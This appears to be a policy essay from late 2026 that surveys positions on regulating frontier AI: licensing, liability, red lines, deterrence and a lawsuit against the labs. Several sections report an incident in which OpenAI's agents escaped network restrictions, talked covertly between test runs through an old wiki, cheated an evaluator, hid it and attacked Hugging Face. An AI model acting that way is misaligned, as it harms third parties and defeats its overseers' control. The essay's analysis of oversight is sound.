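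### Bengio's case for licences

In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio named three threats: misuse by people such as terrorists, the concentration of power, and the loss of control over AI. He wanted developers to show independent experts that a system was safe to train, and later that it was safe to deploy. Under his proposal, governments would license frontier AI as they license medicines, aircraft and nuclear energy.

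Both Altman and Bengio wanted companies to make a safety case before training a model, but only Bengio asked for someone outside the company to judge that case.

Bengio also wanted compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. This works less well for the disasters Bengio fears most. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. A fair premium would be about $1 billion a year, which a leading lab could pay, but no insurer could pay the claim. US law handles the same problem in nuclear power by making reactor operators share a pool of roughly $16 billion and limiting their liability beyond that. After an extinction, nobody would be left to claim, so insurance could support a licence but not replace one.

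Bengio said of the race between the labs: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He added that nobody should count on them to do so. David Sacks had said much the same about whether the labs could slow down, but he used it to argue against new rules. Bengio was a little unfair to the companies, because each is under pressure not to slow down alone, but that pressure is a reason for governments to act, which was his main point.

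### What the UN's scientists found

Bengio co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. Two days before the Council met, the panel published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on the attack on Hugging Face. Its summary covers events from May to July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got round network restrictions, communicated between test runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps.

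The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that loss of control requires a misaligned goal (one that people did not intend), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it, and that all three came together that summer. The panel thought the immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more worried that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done.

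The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control and made no recommendations, so Bengio's request that the Council support licensing was his own, not the panel's advice. The panel's most relevant finding for international controls is that failures can cross borders and no single company or country sees enough incidents to notice every pattern. This is a stronger argument for the shared incident reporting that Altman and Amodei requested than for a world licensing body.

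In its preliminary report that July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had said that governments need evidence to make good rules, but that by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. People who want controls often make this argument. It is a good one, but it could justify almost any precaution against almost any danger, so governments still need some way to judge which dangers are likely.

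### Hinton and Hendrycks

Geoffrey Hinton has changed his position more than most. He used to think that AI more capable than people was 30 to 50 years away, but changed his mind shortly before he left Google in 2023. He did not sign the pause letter, which came out while he was still at Google. In December 2024, soon after receiving the Nobel Prize in Physics, he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years at 10% to 20%. He said that the profit motive would not make companies develop AI safely and that only government regulation could force them to do more safety research. In October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence.

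Hinton's figure of 10% to 20% is best read as a measure of how worried he is, because nobody can calculate such a number. Many other researchers share some of his worry. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

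This is good evidence that the fear did not start in company marketing departments. It is weaker evidence about the danger itself, because people who are good at building neural networks aren't necessarily good at forecasting. In the previous edition of the survey, the share of researchers who gave a figure of at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on how the organisers worded the question. A researcher could also be very worried and still think that an international inspectorate would be useless.

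Dan Hendrycks, who organised the Statement on AI Risk, has become less hopeful about agreements between rivals. In 2023 he said that reducing the risk would require global action. In 2025 he and two co-authors put deterrence first, arguing that if the United States or China came close to building a superintelligence that could dominate the world, the other would sabotage the project by hacking its datacentre or, in an extreme case, bombing it. They expected each government to hold back because it knew this. They wanted governments to make the threat clear and stable, and to keep advanced chips and stolen models away from terrorists.

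Deterrence has the advantage of not needing inspectors or a vote in the Security Council, where permanent members have vetoes. But each government has to know roughly how close the other is to a dangerous system, so the problem of verification remains. A mistake could lead to an attack on a datacentre that was doing nothing unusual, rather than the false accusation it would lead to under a treaty.

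### The complaint about distraction

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors objected to the first of the 2023 letters within days. The pause letter had cited their 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which warned about the costs and biases of large language models. Gebru had left Google in a dispute over that paper. In their reply of 31 March 2023, they said that the harms of AI were already here and came from the acts of people and companies, not from imaginary powerful minds. They listed the exploitation of workers, the taking of data on a huge scale, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data, label synthetic content and take responsibility for the results of their products.

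If these critics are right, the executives' warnings are harmful even when sincere, because ministers have limited time and discussing extinction leaves less of it for problems such as biased hiring tools. The topic also flatters the companies by presenting them as the only ones able to handle such a powerful technology. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) makes this last criticism of technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as its only safe guardians.

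Hendrycks answered the complaint on the day the Statement came out. He wrote that societies can manage several risks at once, so the choice was "yes/and", not "either/or". He thought it would be reckless to look only at present harms or to ignore them.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this disagreement in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which most participants still considered more serious.

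That counts against the simplest version of the complaint, that the public can hold only one fear at a time. It doesn't settle whether politicians or editors neglect one subject for another, because, unlike survey participants, they have to choose what goes on an agenda. Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 civil society groups and individuals complained in a joint letter that the organisers had left out the workers and communities that AI affected most. So there is a fair case that some people's concerns were displaced at that one meeting.

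Elsewhere, there is less evidence that warnings of catastrophe have drawn attention away from ordinary harms. American states have passed many laws on AI, and only a few of them deal with catastrophe. The UN panel's preliminary report described AI-generated child sexual abuse material and chatbots linked to users' deaths, as well as loss of control. If the executives were trying to distract regulators from the ordinary harms of their products, they seem to have had little success.

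Gebru and Bender held the same views in their later work. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that the quest to build AGI grew out of ideologies with roots in eugenics. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con* in 2025, in which they treat predictions of doom and promises of paradise as two versions of the same hype. Some commentators now combine the two positions. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) suspected that Amodei, Altman and Musk might have selfish reasons for backing a slowdown, but warned that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

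### Was it the agents or the company?

After the attack on Hugging Face, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) accused the UN's AI panel of treating a company's failure as a technical mystery. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, they argued that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. They said its developers had given agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few rules, which made a harmful shortcut the logical route.

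Tucker and colleagues also objected to the panel's vocabulary, such as the brief's description of agents that "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward to benefit the group. They argued that nobody should read intentions into a model's written reasoning, because it reflects only which outputs are plausible given the model's training and input. They would rather rely on liability, which already gives governments a reason to act without requiring anyone to accept disputed claims about catastrophe.

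They have a point about language, since "The agents escaped" is much more comfortable for OpenAI than "OpenAI let its software attack another company". But the panel held the company more responsible than they suggest. It explained in the brief that words like "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for behaviour that follows from "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment, and it mentioned the neglected cybersecurity first in its press release.

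When a trained system does something its developers did not want, researchers call that misalignment whether or not the system has a mind, so the argument about intentions matters less than it seems. Even if the agents did exactly what their training led them to do, there is still a problem, because the training led to behaviour the developers did not want.

On liability, the panel noted that courts would struggle to decide what caused an accident, what counts as reasonable care with a new technology, and how a firm could pay for losses greater than its own worth. Those difficulties are real, but they don't apply to a case like Hugging Face, where the victim, the culprit and the damage are all fairly clear. Liability seems a good tool for incidents of that size. It would also give the labs an incentive, which they apparently needed, to secure their sandboxes.

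### LeCun, Ng and the counter-letter

Yann LeCun's views have hardly changed since 2023, though he has left Meta and now chairs his own company, AMI Labs. In October 2026 he said he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents, which he called "totally preventable". He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the labs should have kept their agents confined, but the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also held OpenAI's management responsible.

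At an event in Seoul on 12 October, covered by the Korean outlet inews24, LeCun opposed slowing AI development. He said that, except in mathematics and software development, current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people already have. He expected progress to come gradually and in many fields, so no superhuman system could suddenly appear and take over. He thought that, with suitable safety standards, building AI would be safer than building jet aircraft.

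The comparison with jets shows that people can make a dangerous machine very safe, but it is an odd argument against regulation, because airliners are safe partly thanks to regulators who can ground them. LeCun's exceptions for mathematics and software are also awkward for his argument. An agent needs software skills to break into a company's computers, and mathematics and software together are much of what a lab needs to build its next model.

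Bengio had addressed this kind of argument at a UN event in September, before LeCun's interview came out. He agreed that cybersecurity and monitoring were necessary. But if AI keeps improving and nobody solves alignment, he thought it "almost certain" that some systems would be clever enough to get through our defences, according to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026). Such a system would not have to beat the technical security, because it might persuade a person to help it.

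LeCun and Bengio agree about the July attack more than their tone suggests, but they disagree about whether a well-built sandbox would contain a much more capable agent. Nobody has tested that, and the July attack can't settle it because the sandbox involved was poorly built.

LeCun's quarrel with Amodei has become personal. In November he wrote that Amodei had been exaggerating dangers since GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, "so that open models would be made illegal" and Amodei would stay in control. Faisal (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* that Anthropic denied ever seeking a ban. LeCun was reacting to a video of Amodei's 2023 testimony to Congress, in which Amodei warned that a developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor its use or take it back. That warning is true, whatever Amodei's motives.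 LeCun also has a commercial interest, since AMI Labs is developing a different kind of AI from the language models that Anthropic and OpenAI sell.

When the Statement on AI Risk came out, Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and the education company Coursera, answered that AI would help humanity survive pandemics and climate change, so people who cared about survival should want AI to develop faster. That autumn he said the bad idea that AI could cause human extinction had merged with another bad idea, burdensome licensing. He thought some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models.

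Ng would regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. He argues that an electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and that it makes little sense to hold the motor's manufacturer responsible for the bomb. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before anybody had put them into an application, so rules about use would not have covered them. His position had not softened by July 2025, when he was disappointed that Congress had dropped its ban on state AI laws.

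The largest group of sceptics signed an open letter that BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, published on 18 July 2023. More than 1,370 people signed, most of them in Britain. They wrote that AI was "not an existential threat to humanity" and would be a force for good if people made the right decisions about it. BCS had earlier called the proposed six-month pause unrealistic and said it would help bad actors.

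The signatories wanted a code of conduct, international collaboration and strong regulation, Taylor reported. Rashik Parmar, who ran BCS, also wanted AI professionals to be licensed, much as doctors are, and to meet standards that other countries recognised. A licensed engineer might be more willing to refuse a dangerous order, because losing the licence would end their career. But licensing doctors doesn't remove the need for drug approval, and a team of licensed engineers could still train a model that none of them fully understood. The letter was written three years before the Hugging Face attack, so it is poor evidence of what the signatories believe now.

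### Why licensing might fail

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists associated with Princeton University, have set out one of the most careful versions of the sceptical position. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that it may transform society, but over decades, because people and organisations take a long time to change how they work. They reject the view of AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent.

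They use "nonproliferation" to mean policies that limit who can build or have powerful AI, including licensing. They argue that the knowledge needed to build a strong model is already widespread and the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling, so somebody without a licence will eventually reach it. A government that has relied on licences will then have few other defences. Narayanan wrote in slides for a World Bank conference that nonproliferation makes shocks "much more sudden when they do occur". They also object that licensing concentrates power in a few companies and in the government that supervises them.

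The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* favours resilience, which spreads defences across society, over nonproliferation, which depends on a single chokepoint. Companies would fix weaknesses in their software faster, laboratories would screen orders for dangerous DNA, and governments would protect the press and the labour market. The essay acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, and warns that further delay may force them into measures that cost more and work less well.

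This is the critics' best argument against licensing, and its point about falling costs is very hard to answer. But it shows only that licences become less effective over time. If a licence keeps a dangerous ability in a few hands for two years, governments and companies can use those years to build the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor want. A regulator that sees a model before release can also warn the people whose software the model can break into. Some dangers are hard to build resilience to, however much time there is; the usual example is an engineered virus.

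The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects superintelligence soon, rejects six of their claims in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. These include the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without aligning them. The disagreement about speed matters most for policy, because people who expect the change to take decades see time to build resilience, while those who expect it within three years will want to control AI at a chokepoint, even if that control could easily fail.

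Unlike LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor have publicly revised their views. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), they wrote that they had paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking. By then more incidents had come to light. OpenAI's agents had used an old wiki to communicate when they were not supposed to, and had attacked a software repository to try to upload malicious code.

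They now want the law to make companies clearly liable for what their agents do. They also want standards for how AI companies run themselves, which they describe as a key way to "pace the frontier". That phrase is Amodei's, and adopting it is quite a change for two of the best-known critics of AI doom. They still think that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, that new money should go to control before alignment, and that governments should deal with specific risks such as hacking and biological weapons one at a time.

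They also still believe that trouble will arrive gradually. They point out that the agents were discovered while still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. This is only partly reassuring, because clumsy agents are easier to catch, so the known cases would look clumsy even if a few better ones had gone unnoticed.

### Red lines and a ban

Other campaigners think the executives ask for too little. On 22 September 2025, a year before Altman and Amodei addressed the Council, Ressa announced a Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, ten Nobel laureates and some staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. None of the three companies' chief executives signed. The signatories wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 to ban certain uses and behaviours of AI, and to enforce the bans.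 Their examples included giving AI command of nuclear weapons and AI systems copying themselves without human permission.

A red line is easier to negotiate than a general standard, because countries can accept one without agreeing on anything else. Amodei's proposed ban on AI-built biological weapons was effectively a red line, though he did not call it one. Governments have not reached an agreement on red lines, and the deadline is less than a month away.

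A month after the red lines call, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported developing it. They included Hinton, Bengio, Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and may span the widest political range of any appeal about AI. The heads of the three leading labs did not sign.

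The two conditions give the public a say, whereas under Altman and Brockman's limits labs would agree on the thresholds among themselves. But broad scientific agreement could take a very long time, since LeCun and Bengio disagree even about a sandbox. Dean Ball, who later signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement as an OpenAI employee, complained that the text was too vague for anyone to turn into policy. He was right that it lacks a mechanism, as the Statement on AI Risk did, but it is much clearer than that statement about what its supporters want.

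The institute became more practical in 2026. The day after the Council's meeting, its president, Anthony Aguirre, welcomed the talk of pacing and coordination but called for solutions that countries could enforce at once. Aguirre made four demands of every government:

- license AI companies, which would have to guarantee that a system is safe and controllable before they develop it and again before they release it
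- make companies liable for harm, and executives criminally liable for significant harm
- halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement
- shut companies out of the market if they can't meet basic safety requirements.

Countries could start on most of this without a treaty, so it is more realistic than it first sounds. A country with no frontier AI developer can still deny foreign developers access to its market, and losing a market as large as the EU would be expensive for them.

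The halt is the hardest part, because someone would have to decide where ordinary help with code ends and self-improvement begins. A country without a leading lab would also have no work of its own to halt. Executives would certainly take criminal liability seriously, but it might lead some of them to hide incidents they would otherwise have reported.

The table sets these demands beside what the two chief executives told the Council.

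| Appeal | Who would act | What would have to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025 | Governments, by agreement | Whatever uses and behaviours they agree to forbid |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | Not named | Development of superintelligence, until both conditions hold |
| Future of Life Institute, 2026 | Each country | Unlicensed systems and recursive self-improvement |
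| Altman and Amodei at the Council, 2026 | Mostly governments, together | Use of AI to make biological weapons |

### The lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, the American consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices, and cited the company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

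California's unfair competition law partly suits the purpose because a court can order a company to stop an unfair practice before it does more harm. A private plaintiff usually has to show that it lost money or property because of the practice. The state's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to deal with the practice, which may help the non-profits. But judges can decline cases that would require them to settle complicated economic policy, and whether five companies may keep developing AI is a highly complicated question of economic policy.

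The warnings help the plaintiffs show that the companies knew about the danger. Anthropic will struggle to call the fear far-fetched when its chief executive has told the Security Council that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. But most of the warnings concern future systems, and a company that says its industry's products might one day be catastrophic has not admitted that today's are unlawful. Each company can also say that it asked for rules and governments didn't write them.

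A victory would bind only these five defendants, and their competitors in China could carry on. It could also leave outsiders knowing less about what the people closest to these systems fear. If a court treats an executive's public warning as evidence against the company, lawyers at every lab will advise their clients to stop giving warnings.
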